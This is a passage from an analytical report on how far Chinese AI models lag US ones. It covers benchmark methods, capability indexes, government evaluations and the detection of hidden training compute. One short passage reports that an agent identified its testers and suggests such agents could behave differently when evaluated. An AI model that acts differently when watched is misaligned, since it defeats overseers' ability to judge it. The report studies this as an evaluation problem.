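| GPQA-Diamond | 87% | 90% |
| SMT 2025 | 92% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | 92% | 97% |

CAISI may have changed its settings between the two reports. If it didn't, the comparison with GPT-5 must depend heavily on harder tests such as PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. CAISI's table for V4 has no GPT-5 scores, so readers can't confirm this.

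Still, CAISI has published findings that favor Chinese models, which suggests it isn't only trying to make them look bad. In 2025 it found that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than a comparable American one, but in 2026 it reported that DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven tests. It also called GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. For that assessment, CAISI dropped ARC-AGI-2, one of the tests on which V4 had done worst, but added ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark on which GLM-5.2 did badly.

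Outside evidence on CAISI's evaluations is mixed. AISI and CAISI both found GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, though AISI's simulated attack gave a lower result. The two institutes share software and publish together, so they are not fully independent. The Decoder objected that CAISI's chart showed the gap between the countries widening, while the commercial Artificial Analysis index showed it holding fairly steady. That disagreement is about the trend and doesn't show that CAISI was wrong about V4.

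No well-known tester in this dispute is clearly neutral. A test that a third country designed and later published in full would do more to resolve the dispute than another round of testing by either government.

### The joint test of Kimi K3

UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3's hacking ability on July 23, 2026. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build working attacks, K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The Decoder reports that the leading American models averaged 76.2%. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached step 28.5.

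K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models did so in six or seven. Ten attempts is a small sample, since a model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 35% chance of failing all ten. With slightly worse luck, the institutes would have reported that K3 couldn't complete the attack.

The institutes' overall hacking score for K3 is based only on ExploitBench, whose 41 tasks all involve flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. A model that was bad at that one kind of work would look bad at hacking in general. K3 was also well behind on the simulated network, which is a different kind of test, so the main finding is fairly safe. K3's exact position on the institutes' chart is much less certain.

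The institutes didn't name the American models behind the 76% average. In CAISI's report on GLM-5.2, published six days earlier, the best score on ExploitBench was 57%, from Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The higher average must therefore come from stronger models or a different setup. The setup probably did change a little, because GLM-5.2's score rose from 21% to 24% between the reports, but that change is far too small to explain the difference.

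As in CAISI's other capability tests, the American models ran without the outer safety filters that ordinary customers get. K3's built-in safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. The gap in what an ordinary user could do with the models was therefore smaller than the gap in their scores.

UK AISI and CAISI reasonably called their results preliminary, since Moonshot hadn't yet released the weights. AISI intended to test K3 on its usual tasks after the release, but its list of publications up to late October includes no such test. AISI did test K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, on simulated networks.

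### Speed and lasting value

The think tank CNAS has recommended that the Commerce Department publish a national security assessment within 72 hours of any major Chinese release, according to a translation in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026). The Chinese editors warned readers that the CNAS report was written from the standpoint of American interests. CAISI has taken longer than 72 hours, publishing its results 36 days after the release of Kimi K2 Thinking, about a week after V4, 31 days after GLM-5.2 and, for hacking alone, seven days after K3. In 72 hours testers could probably find obvious security flaws, such as obeying instructions hidden in an email, which is part of what CNAS wants, but they would struggle to run enough tests to say how far behind a model is.

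Even with more time, testers can miss some problems. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in November that Chinese models can behave differently in ways "ordinary evaluations may not detect". A model could score well on every benchmark and still have a flaw that appears only in certain circumstances. Some AI agents can also work out where they are. In an experiment at UK AISI, an agent in a sealed-off test environment identified the institute by name. Such an agent could in principle behave better or worse for its testers than for its users.

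Test results also go out of date when a lab updates its model. CAISI tested a preview of V4 Pro in April. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* (2026) describes an August 13 version that replaced the preview, so CAISI's scores may not apply to the V4 Pro that people have downloaded since.

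## Turning test scores into months of lag

Informed estimates of China's lag in 2026 ranged from a few weeks to a year. Ryan Fedasiuk gave the shortest, a "matter of weeks", in a quote published by Flanders-China. Zhang Yaqin, the founding dean of an AI institute at Tsinghua University, put the lag at two to three months in China Daily. CNAS gave a range of 3 to 12 months, according to Huxiu, and CAISI measured a lag of eight months for DeepSeek V4.

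These people's estimates differ more than their views of the models do. They chose different Chinese models, different tests and different rules for counting months. For K3, the choice of tests mattered most, but changing the counting rule alone can turn a four-month lag into a six-month one.

### From answers to a scale

An analyst first needs a single scale for models that may have taken different tests. CAISI builds one with item response theory, a method from school testing that estimates the students' ability and the questions' difficulty from the same set of answers. Here the models are the students. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the model solves the task with probability

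p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the recorded successes and failures. For the V4 evaluation, these results came from 35 models and 16 benchmarks.

The formula is easier to use with odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. When two models try the same task, its difficulty cancels out, so the ratio of their odds depends only on their abilities. CAISI scales its scores so that a 400-point lead means ten times the odds. V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260, a difference of 460 points:

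10^(460/400) ≈ 14

GPT-5.5 therefore has about 14 times V4's odds of solving any given task. If V4 has a 10% chance, GPT-5.5 has 61%, and if V4 has 50%, GPT-5.5 has 93%. If V4 has a 90% chance, GPT-5.5 has 99%, so the two models look almost equal on easy tests.

The factor of 14 applies to single tasks and won't match the overall scores on a benchmark. GPT-5.5 scored 79% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and V4 scored 46%, so GPT-5.5's odds of success were only 4.4 times V4's. A benchmark usually includes some tasks that both models nearly always solve and some that neither can, and these bring the averages closer together. The formula also assumes that every task separates strong models from weak ones equally sharply, so it never fits perfectly.

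To convert points to months, CAISI looked for an American model about as capable as V4 and found GPT-5, which was about eight months older. American labs had therefore gained roughly 460 points in eight and a half months, or 54 a month. V4's score has a margin of error of 28 points, which changes the lag by only about two weeks in either direction.

That margin doesn't cover the choice of tests, which matters much more. CAISI gives equal weight to five domains, and its results for V4 include only one test of abstract reasoning, ARC-AGI-2. About a fifth of V4's score therefore probably depends on one set of puzzles it did badly on. CAISI had dropped those puzzles by July, when it found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched a model six months older. The two lags therefore aren't strictly comparable, though GLM-5.2 may have been closer to the frontier than V4.

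### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index (the ECI) applies the same idea to whole benchmarks. A pseudonymous commentator, scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains that each benchmark has two numbers. Its difficulty is the capability a model needs to score 50%, and its slope is how sharply scores rise as capability increases. In symbols:

expected score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

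CAISI's version has no slope. Epoch AI sets the scale of its index by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a score of zero has no meaning.

A model doesn't need results from every test to get an ECI score, but the score is very uncertain if it has only a few. Epoch AI scores Alibaba's Qwen3-Max at 143.8, with a 90% interval from 140.5 to 157.8. A score at the top of that interval would have put Qwen3-Max nearly eight points ahead of the best American model of the time.

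The frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out, so one point equals about 26 days of progress. Models without reasoning had improved by only 6 points a year, so a point corresponded to two months. The same gap in points therefore used to mean more than twice as many months. The blogger thezvi wrote in *On Kimi K3* that China was fewer months behind than before, "but the months are denser now".

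### DeepSeek-R1 by hand

Anyone can calculate a lag from Epoch AI's published scores, as long as all the scores come from the same version of the index. Epoch AI refits the whole index when new results arrive, which shifts the scores slightly. R1, for example, has 139.3 points in an older version and 139.7 in the version of September 1, 2026. All the calculations below use the September 1 version.

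DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025. Its score of 139.72 lies between those of two OpenAI models that had each led the index:

- o1-mini, released September 12, 2024, with 136.64 points
- o1, released December 17, 2024, with 142.67 points

R1 was therefore between 1.1 months behind (counting from o1) and 4.3 months behind (counting from o1-mini). To get a single figure, assume that the frontier rose in a straight line between the two releases. R1's score is about halfway up:

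(139.72 − 136.64) / (142.67 − 136.64) ≈ 0.51

The two releases were 96 days apart, and 51% of that is 49 days. The frontier would have reached R1's level on October 31, 2024, which was 81 days, or 2.7 months, before R1 came out.

R1's score has a 90% interval from 137.29 to 140.81. The lower score gives a lag of 3.9 months, and the higher score gives 2.1. The OpenAI scores are uncertain too. If the errors in all three scores were large and shifted the lag in the same direction, it could be as short as 1.2 months or as long as 4.5, though errors that large would rarely occur together.

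The same method puts V3, which DeepSeek released 25 days before R1, 4.9 months behind. Dario Amodei had estimated a lag of seven to ten months. V3's score is less certain than R1's, and a score at the low end of its interval would make the lag 7.7 months, so Amodei may have been right.

### Averages and matching rules

Epoch AI calculates its average Chinese lag of seven months differently. For every day since 2023, it takes the best Chinese model available and finds how long it had been since the leading American model scored no higher. It treats scores within one point of each other as equal.

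The average daily lag is longer than the lag on release days because a model falls further behind every day until a better one replaces it. R1 was 2.7 months behind at release. It was still the best Chinese model on May 27, 2025, the day before DeepSeek updated it, and by then it was 6.8 months behind. An observer who quotes the lag on the day of an exciting launch will nearly always give a shorter figure than one who quotes the average.

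Epoch AI reports a minimum lag of four months, although R1's interpolated lag was under three. This is probably because Epoch AI counts from the most recent American model that the Chinese model has matched. For R1, that was o1-mini, which was 4.3 months older.

The 14-month maximum is the time Chinese labs took to match GPT-4, from March 2023 to May 2024. This figure depends on the one-point tolerance and on the version of the index. In the September 2026 version, the first Chinese model to match GPT-4 without the tolerance was Alibaba's Qwen2.5 in September 2024, 18 months after GPT-4. Epoch AI's data also start in January 2023, so they can't show the full lag of a Chinese model that had only caught up with American models from 2021. The 2023 estimates of two or three years may therefore have been less wrong than the 14-month maximum suggests.

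Epoch AI has also compared open-weight models with closed ones, and the rule for deciding when a model has caught up affects this lag even more. Between January and late May 2026, the best open-weight model trailed by an average of four months. Epoch AI repeatedly resampled its benchmark results at random, refitted the index each time, and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. This rule favors the open model. If the open model's best estimate had to be strictly higher, the lag would be six months.

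The average gap over the same period was 8 points, or almost seven months at 14 points a year. The same data can therefore support a lag of four, six or seven months. The stricter figures seem better for describing where the follower stands, since a model with a 5% chance of being ahead is probably behind. The four-month figure measures something narrower, how recently the frontier was at a level the follower might plausibly have reached.

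Epoch AI estimated earlier that open-weight models lagged by an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025. That is much shorter than the Chinese lag over nearly the same period, partly because the estimate included American open-weight models. In July 2024, for example, Meta's Llama 3.1 scored 129.0, while the best Chinese model at the time had 125.3.

### Kimi K3 by each method

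Two days after Moonshot launched K3, the model had no official ECI score, so scaling01 calculated a preliminary score of 155.5 from the available benchmarks. Epoch AI later gave K3 a score of 157.3. The table shows how the lag changes with the index and the rule.

| Scale and rule | K3's lag in months |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, nearest American models | 1.2–1.6 |
| Artificial Analysis index, trend lines | 2.9 |
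| Preliminary ECI, nearest American models | 4.4–5.3 |
| Preliminary ECI, trend lines | 6.1 |
| Epoch AI's own ECI score, nearest American models | 4.4–5.3 (4.9 interpolated) |
| Forward-looking, to the estimated level of Mythos Preview | 11 |

Epoch AI's own score puts K3 between GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, as the preliminary score did, so the range is unchanged. If we count only the uncertainty in K3's score, the lag could be from 3.8 to 7.3 months. That rules out "a matter of weeks" and fits thezvi's estimate of at least four months and most likely six.

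The shortest lag estimates come from the Artificial Analysis index, where K3 ranked between Anthropic's Opus 4.8, which was 49 days (1.6 months) old, and Fable 5, which was 37 days old. Even on that index, 1.6 months may be too short, because Artificial Analysis (2026) judged K3 comparable to both Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released in April. If GPT-5.5 was level with K3, the frontier had reached that level 2.8 months earlier.

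The rest of the difference comes from what the indexes measure. By scaling01's count, agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and K3 was strong at both. On a test of professional office work, it was rated 1,668, against 1,600 for Opus 4.8 and 1,760 for Fable 5. The ECI includes very hard mathematics, where K3 was weak. An employer choosing a model for office tasks might reasonably prefer the Artificial Analysis index, but the ECI is better for comparing overall capability.

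Moonshot's own tests made K3 look even closer. It published results on 35 benchmarks. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. Of the 35 tests, 24 measured vision or agent skills, and none measured hacking, chemistry, biology or the handling of very long texts. A reader who only counted wins could have missed this and concluded that the lag was a few days, because GPT-5.6 Sol was a week old.

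Trend lines reduce the effect of chance in release dates because they compare the overall progress of each country's models, but they can also hide a real jump. K3 was above the earlier Chinese trend, so the 6.1-month lag calculated from the two trend lines partly reflects the models that came before it.

### How long catching up takes

The 11 months in the last row is a forecast. Anthropic released Mythos Preview to a limited group in April 2026, and the commentator scaling01 estimated its ECI score at 161 by converting figures from Anthropic's version of the index. Extending the Chinese trend line, scaling01 expected a Chinese model to reach that score around March 7, 2027, with a range from late December 2026 to mid-June 2027. Moonshot's trend was steeper and would reach it on December 23, 2026.

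Past catch-up times are a check on that forecast. The table covers GPT-4 and every later model that raised Epoch AI's frontier by more than two points and that a Chinese model had matched by the end of August 2026.

| American model | Released | First Chinese model with an equal or higher score | Months to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Qwen2.5, September 2024 | 18.2 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4.3 |
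| o1 | December 2024 | Qwen3 (July version), July 2025 | 7.2 |
| o3 | April 2025 | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | 9.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | GLM-5.1, April 2026 | 8.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Qwen3.7-Max, May 2026 | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 7.1 |

Since o1, Chinese labs have taken between six and nine and a half months to match each of these models. A lag of eleven months for Mythos Preview would be longer than any of those, though tighter chip rules and better protection against distillation could cause one that long. At the recent pace, a Chinese model would reach a score of 161 between October 2026 and January 2027. The table leaves out two frontier models that no Chinese model had matched by September 1. GPT-5.4 Pro had then been unmatched for almost six months, and GPT-5.5 Pro for more than four.

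### Percentage gaps

News reports often give the gap as a percentage, which usually can't be turned into months. Stanford's 2026 AI Index reported that the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7% in March and that the gap had "effectively closed", according to China Daily.

The 2.7% compares ratings of 1,503 and 1,464. These are Elo-type ratings, like those of chess players, which depend on how often one model beats another in direct comparisons. Only the difference between two ratings means anything. A 39-point lead means that the leader wins about 56% of the time:

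1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56

The scale's zero point is arbitrary, and moving it changes the percentage gap without changing how often each model wins. If Stanford's source had started its scale 1,000 points lower, the same two models would have ratings of 503 and 464, and the gap would be 8.4%. If it had started 1,000 points higher, the gap would be 1.6%.

Percentage differences between models' scores mean little because they depend on the scale. DeepSeek V4's score is 37% lower than GPT-5.5's on CAISI's scale but only 6% lower on the ECI.

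Percentages of tasks solved have a real zero, but the gaps between them shrink near the top of the scale. On SMT, a mathematics test, V4 solved 95.7% of the problems and GPT-5.5 solved 98.7%, according to CAISI. V4 failed more than three times as often, even though the scores differ by only 3 percentage points.

Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate of the gap, which fell from 9% in May to 3% in October, is hard to interpret for the same reason. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* mentions the LiveBench ranking but doesn't explain how Bloomberg calculated the percentage. The fall is some evidence that Chinese models improved relative to American ones on whatever tests Bloomberg used. It doesn't show that the lag in months shrank by two-thirds, because a percentage point may correspond to a few days of progress at one level of performance and several months at another.

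### Different lags for different skills

A model can lead in one skill and be far behind in another. K3's results in July 2026 ranged from first place to a lag of more than seven months.

In front-end coding, Kimi K3 had no lag. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* gives it a rating of 1,679, based on users' preferences, ahead of Fable 5 at 1,631. On an Elo-type scale, that lead means users would prefer Kimi K3 in about 57% of comparisons with Fable 5.

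K3 did much worse on hard mathematics. It solved about 39% of the most difficult level of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of research-level problems, while some American models solved close to 90%. scaling01 noted that K3's preliminary FrontierMath results were behind those of GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old. The lag in this kind of mathematics was therefore more than seven months, although Chinese models had for some time scored about as well as American ones on school mathematics tests.

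Britain's AISI has made the most careful estimates of the lag in hacking. For each model it tests, it finds an older closed model with a similar success rate and counts the months between the two releases, rather than putting models on a common scale. Its main comparison used 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models from four months earlier at all four levels of difficulty, and V4 Pro matched a model from five months earlier. Only eight of the tasks were at the expert level, where the danger is greatest, so the comparison is least reliable at that level.

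AISI's published range of 4 to 7 months describes GLM-5.2 better than it describes open-weight models in general. The upper figure is GLM-5.2's lag on simulated networks, where V4 Pro lagged by more than seven months.

AISI's earlier range of 6 to 10 months comes from internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI hasn't published those results in the same detail, so outsiders can't check how much of the narrowing comes from the choice of models. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave a similar range of 4 to 8 months for open models in general, based on other organisations' data.

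Some differences don't convert into months. On ExploitBench, K3 failed to run arbitrary code on the target, the most serious kind of attack, in any of the 41 tasks. UK AISI and CAISI found that the best models did so in an average of 20 tasks. K3's overall score of 32% came entirely from the earlier steps of an attack. A defender who read only that K3 was a few months behind wouldn't know that it couldn't yet do the most dangerous part.

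### Release dates and completion dates

All these lags use models' release dates, because outsiders rarely know when a lab finished a model. Delays before release affect the lag only if American and Chinese labs hold their models back for different lengths of time.

Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview starting on February 24, 2026, six weeks before its limited release. Kimi K2.5 took 9.4 months to match OpenAI's o3 counting from o3's release, but 13.2 months counting from its announcement. The longer figure may overstate the lag, since the o3 that OpenAI showed in December 2024 wasn't necessarily the same as the one it released in April 2025.

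Chinese labs also finish models some time before releasing them, as DeepSeek did with R1. But scaling01 thinks American labs do much more safety testing before release, which could add about a month to the true lag. That is a guess, though the direction is probably right. Models that labs never release would add more, but ordinary test scores can't measure how much.

### Whether the gap is closing

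The next table applies the R1 method to every Chinese model from R1 to the end of August 2026 that raised the Chinese record on Epoch AI's index by at least one point.

| Chinese model | Released | ECI score | Frontier reached that score | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | October 2024 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May version) | May 2025 | 142.0 | December 2024 | 5.7 |
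| Qwen3 (July version) | July 2025 | 144.8 | April 2025 | 3.8 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | April 2025 | 6.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | June 2025 | 7.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | March 2026 | 149.4 | July 2025 | 8.2 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 150.9 | October 2025 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 153.6 | November 2025 | 5.8 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | February 2026 | 4.9 |

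The lag grew during 2025, reached about eight months in March 2026 and then shrank to about five, so an analyst can get almost any trend by choosing where to start. Measured from R1 to K3, the Chinese record rose by about 12 points a year, slower than the American frontier's 14, and the gap seems to widen. Measured from Kimi K2 Thinking to K3, it rose by about 16 a year, and the gap seems to narrow. Each lag has error bars of one to three months, so the smaller movements are meaningless, and the safest reading is that the gap was roughly steady over these 18 months.

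DeepSeek V4 Pro isn't in the table because it didn't set a Chinese record. It scored 149.2 in April 2026, when GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6 had already passed 150. By the same method, V4 was 9.1 months behind, close to CAISI's estimate of eight, but Kimi K2.6, released the same week, was six months behind. CAISI called V4 the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, which was probably true. But if the ECI ranks these models correctly, people who took CAISI's estimate as the lag of Chinese AI as a whole probably overstated that lag by about two months.

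Forecasts of whether and when Chinese models will overtake American ones also depend on the index. In July scaling01 extended the trend lines and found that this would happen in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index, but never on the ECI. The Artificial Analysis forecast soon looked doubtful. By early December the best American model was 18 points ahead on that index, although Artificial Analysis had changed its tests in the meantime.

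Epoch AI's September scores don't cover the models released that autumn, so the latest claims of a widening gap are hard to check. In late November Ahmed wrote that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. K3 alone would have been 9.3 months behind by then, because four months had passed since its release. The overall lag would have been the same if no Chinese lab had clearly improved on K3. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro in October and Z.ai released GLM-5.4 in November, so the lag depends on whether either model was much better than K3 overall.

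## Judging models that are never released

Test scores cover only models that outsiders can use. A lab can keep its best model for its own staff, sell it only to chosen customers or in its own country, or build it in secret for a state. Outsiders lose little evidence when a lab delays a release by a few weeks, and nearly all of it when a state hides the whole project.

### Models that only staff can use

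Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, and announced the model on April 7. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) calls it the company's most capable model to date. During those six weeks, anyone who ranked labs by their public models left out one of the strongest models in existence.

The effect on a measured lag depends on how long each side waits:

lag between finished models = lag between releases + leader's delay − follower's delay

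Kimi K3, for example, came out 4.9 months after American models had reached its level. Suppose OpenAI had held those models back for about 1.4 months, as long as Anthropic held Mythos Preview. If Moonshot released K3 as soon as it was ready, the lag between the finished models was 6.3 months. If Moonshot also waited 1.4 months, the lag was 4.9 months, and if it waited three months, the lag was only 3.3. Outsiders don't know how long either company waited. Even the February date for Mythos Preview is approximate, because Anthropic may have kept improving the early version.

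The formula doesn't help with a model that a lab never releases, because such a model has no release date and usually no independent scores. Outsiders then depend on the developer's own figures, which are easy to misread. Anthropic measured Mythos Preview on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and a day after publishing the system card, it changed the wording so that readers wouldn't confuse its version with the public index.

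A strong internal model may also have visible effects, such as a run of scientific results. But *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) points out that these effects could appear late if a developer used the model only internally, for instance to speed up AI research.

A lab knows how good its own unreleased models are but has to guess about its competitors'. The Washington Times (2025) reported that before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, it told senior US officials it believed it was four to six months ahead of its competitors. DeepSeek released a preview of its reasoning model ten weeks after OpenAI's release, and the full model, R1, a little over four months after it. OpenAI's estimate was therefore about right for R1 but too long for the preview.

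Labs can also release a model in part. Anthropic sells one model in two forms, according to its system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted, and only a few trusted partners can use it. A tester in Beijing who gave Fable 5 a set of hacking tasks would mostly be measuring the safeguards.

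### From open weights to closed services

In spring 2026 some Chinese labs stopped publishing the weights of their newest models. ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* reports that Alibaba offered Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3.5-Omni only through its cloud, and that Z.ai did the same with GLM-5-Turbo. Tencent and Baidu already kept their main models closed.

ChinaTalk's explanation is that the Chinese labs need money. Gulf investors have put about $15 billion into OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with about $100 million into MiniMax and Zhipu. The Chinese government praises open source in policy documents but hasn't funded it.

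ChinaTalk expected some companies to keep publishing weights, but for models "that aren't quite at the Chinese frontier". Within months, however, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, which set the Chinese record on Epoch AI's index. Z.ai also went back to open weights with GLM-5.2. The shift away from open weights is therefore only partial, and a lab can reverse it from one model to the next.

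Outsiders can still score a closed model if they can buy access. Epoch AI gave Qwen 3.6 Plus a score, for example. But they lose several things:

- They can't count the parameters, so they can't use the usual formula to estimate training compute.
- They can't retrain the model to remove its refusals. American labs give CAISI versions without the outer filters, but a Chinese lab has no reason to, so a low hacking score could mean that the model was unable to do the task or that it was unwilling.
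- They can't save a copy and repeat the test a year later.
- They have to send their private questions to the developer's servers, so a government may have to choose between testing the model and keeping its best benchmark secret.

If a lab sells only at home, foreign testers also need a local customer's account, which they could lose at any time. Chinese observers of American labs have worked under similar conditions for some time. OpenAI doesn't serve Chinese users directly, and Anthropic estimated that cutting off Chinese customers had cost it several hundred million dollars in revenue. The fake accounts that Anthropic found show that people can get around such bans, so a determined government could probably still test a model sold only in China.

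Beijing may restrict access further. China AI Dispatch's *The Silicon Curtain* cites a July 2026 Reuters report that China's commerce ministry had spent a month talking with companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting overseas access to the country's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. The host of the Trivium China Podcast, carried by the Sinica Podcast, said the limits, which were still under discussion, might cover transfers of weights and training data. That same month, days after K3's launch, Xi Jinping committed to open source in a speech in Shanghai. The hosts of ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* wondered whether the commitment would hold, and whether Beijing had any way to stop a lab from publishing a dangerous model's weights.

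ChinaTalk had also described three ways in which a Chinese equivalent of Mythos might appear. The state might barely intervene, it might let ministries and trusted companies use the model first, or the model might stay inside labs and ministries while the public heard only rumours. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro, which matched Mythos 5 on some hacking tests, remained in public view.

Governments can also limit contact between people. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. Foreign observers therefore have fewer chances to hear about unreleased work at conferences.

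### How large a hidden site would be

A secret project needs chips, which need electricity and cooling. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, allows about 1.6 kilowatts for each Nvidia H100, including its share of the server and the cooling. At that rate, the 2,048 chips that DeepSeek used to train V3 would draw about 3 megawatts. A training run as large as Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5 would take about 21,000 H100s three months if they ran at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, and would draw about 34 megawatts.

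The difference matters because satellite images reliably identify data centres only above about 10 megawatts, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). At smaller sites, the cooling equipment that reveals a data centre looks less unusual.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling | How it looks from above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plants | Odd on a building of only 2,000 square metres |
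| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Like a hospital, hotel or supermarket |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Outdoor condensers | Fits in a 12-metre container |

The 10-megawatt threshold comes from a single study, in which a computer program classified satellite images. The program found every data centre above that size and missed all four smaller ones. Satellites would therefore probably show a site big enough to train GPT-5 but could easily miss one big enough to train V3.

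These figures are for sites that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten don't think observers can rule out a hidden facility with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the larger one would be difficult to hide. A builder could put a facility underground or inside what looks like a factory. Underwater sites are another possibility, but *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) describes it as unclear whether anyone could build them at the scale needed to train frontier models. Baker and colleagues add that very few companies have experience with such construction, so hiring one would bring in more people who might talk.

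A state could also hide the electricity supply. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) calculates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts and notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts. It also reports that chips' performance per watt improves about 1.6-fold a year. After three years at that rate, a site just below the satellite threshold could do the work of 40,000 of today's H100s.

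### Many small sites

A lab can split a training run between sites. In one method, DiLoCo, each group of chips trains its own copy of the model and exchanges updates with the others only occasionally, so the groups don't need to share a building. This takes somewhat more computing overall, and every site needs enough memory for the whole model.

Parshall studied how electricity records might be used to find such a network in the United States. The smallest site in the study has 16 H100s, the most that a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American AI safety group, would leave unregistered. It would draw about 26 kilowatts, some 20 times as much as an average American home, so it would be hard to hide in a house. About 943,000 of the country's 5.9 million commercial buildings use that much on average, but most businesses use less power at night, while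 a training site runs around the clock. Of 796 larger buildings with measured records, only six had a load nearly as flat as a training site's, so inspectors could visit every building with such a load.

An operator could avoid this by putting the chips behind the meter of a much larger electricity user. Parshall assumes that somebody would notice unless the host used at least five times as much power as the hidden chips. On that assumption, only about fifty industrial plants in the country, such as refineries and steel mills, use enough power for an operator to hide 20,000 H100s at a single site. An operator could hide sixteen chips in any building that averages 128 kilowatts.

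Smaller sites have far more places to hide, but a network of them also gives inspectors more chances to find one. If inspectors visit a random fraction *f* of the possible hosts and always recognise hidden chips, the chance that they find at least one of *k* sites is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one hidden site, inspectors would have to visit 95% of the possible hosts if there were one hidden site, 26% if there were ten and 3% if there were a hundred. Parshall concludes that in many scenarios this would take about as many visits as American workplace-safety inspectors already make, around 30,000 a year.

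Utilities have detected electricity users much smaller than a training site. Sacramento's utility flagged customers who averaged more than 3.8 kilowatts and gave the lists to the police. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s, at sites that Parshall estimates used 20 to 40 kilowatts each. The utility there compared the power flowing into parts of its network with the power its meters recorded, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%. This comparison would not reveal a training site that pays its bills, because the meters would record all the power it used.

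The larger problem for a foreign observer is access. Parshall's study assumes the evader is a private operator in a country whose authorities want to find it, and it leaves out power generated off the grid. A state that runs a secret project also controls the meters and the inspectors. The 95% figure therefore describes what a government could achieve at home, or what a treaty could require, not what Washington could see in China today. MIRI concludes in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* that an evader would be "highly unlikely" to keep such an operation secret, but this also assumes international cooperation, which would come from a treaty MIRI is promoting.

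### Missing chips

Observers can also look for chips they can't account for. Of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's data, Koopmanschap and Barten count 15.7 million that Epoch AI has traced to the company that owns them. Another 1.1 million went to China and 3.4 million to other owners, some of them unknown. Koopmanschap and Barten think more work could trace much of this remainder, leaving about a million chips, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. Smuggled chips are the obvious source for a hidden cluster in China, since they make up about a third of the country's computing power by Epoch AI's median estimate.

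In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to regulate AI together. The group made the most explicit estimate of how much AI computing power China could divert in that scenario without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. Its 80% interval, quoted in a comment on *Additional research for Plan A*, is 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's total. The estimate assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and that the United States carries out its side competently. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) gives a similar figure, saying that inspectors could track down 98.5% of existing chips, leaving 1.5% unaccounted for.

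Even with a success rate of 98.5%, the remainder could be enough to train a strong model. Applied to today's 20 million H100-equivalents, the group's interval comes to between 20,000 and 280,000. At the low end, a training run the size of GPT-5's would take about three months, and one the size of Grok 4's almost two years. The interval is a judgement by forecasters who say their team disagreed about it, and nobody has tested it against a real attempt to hide chips.

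### People and intelligence

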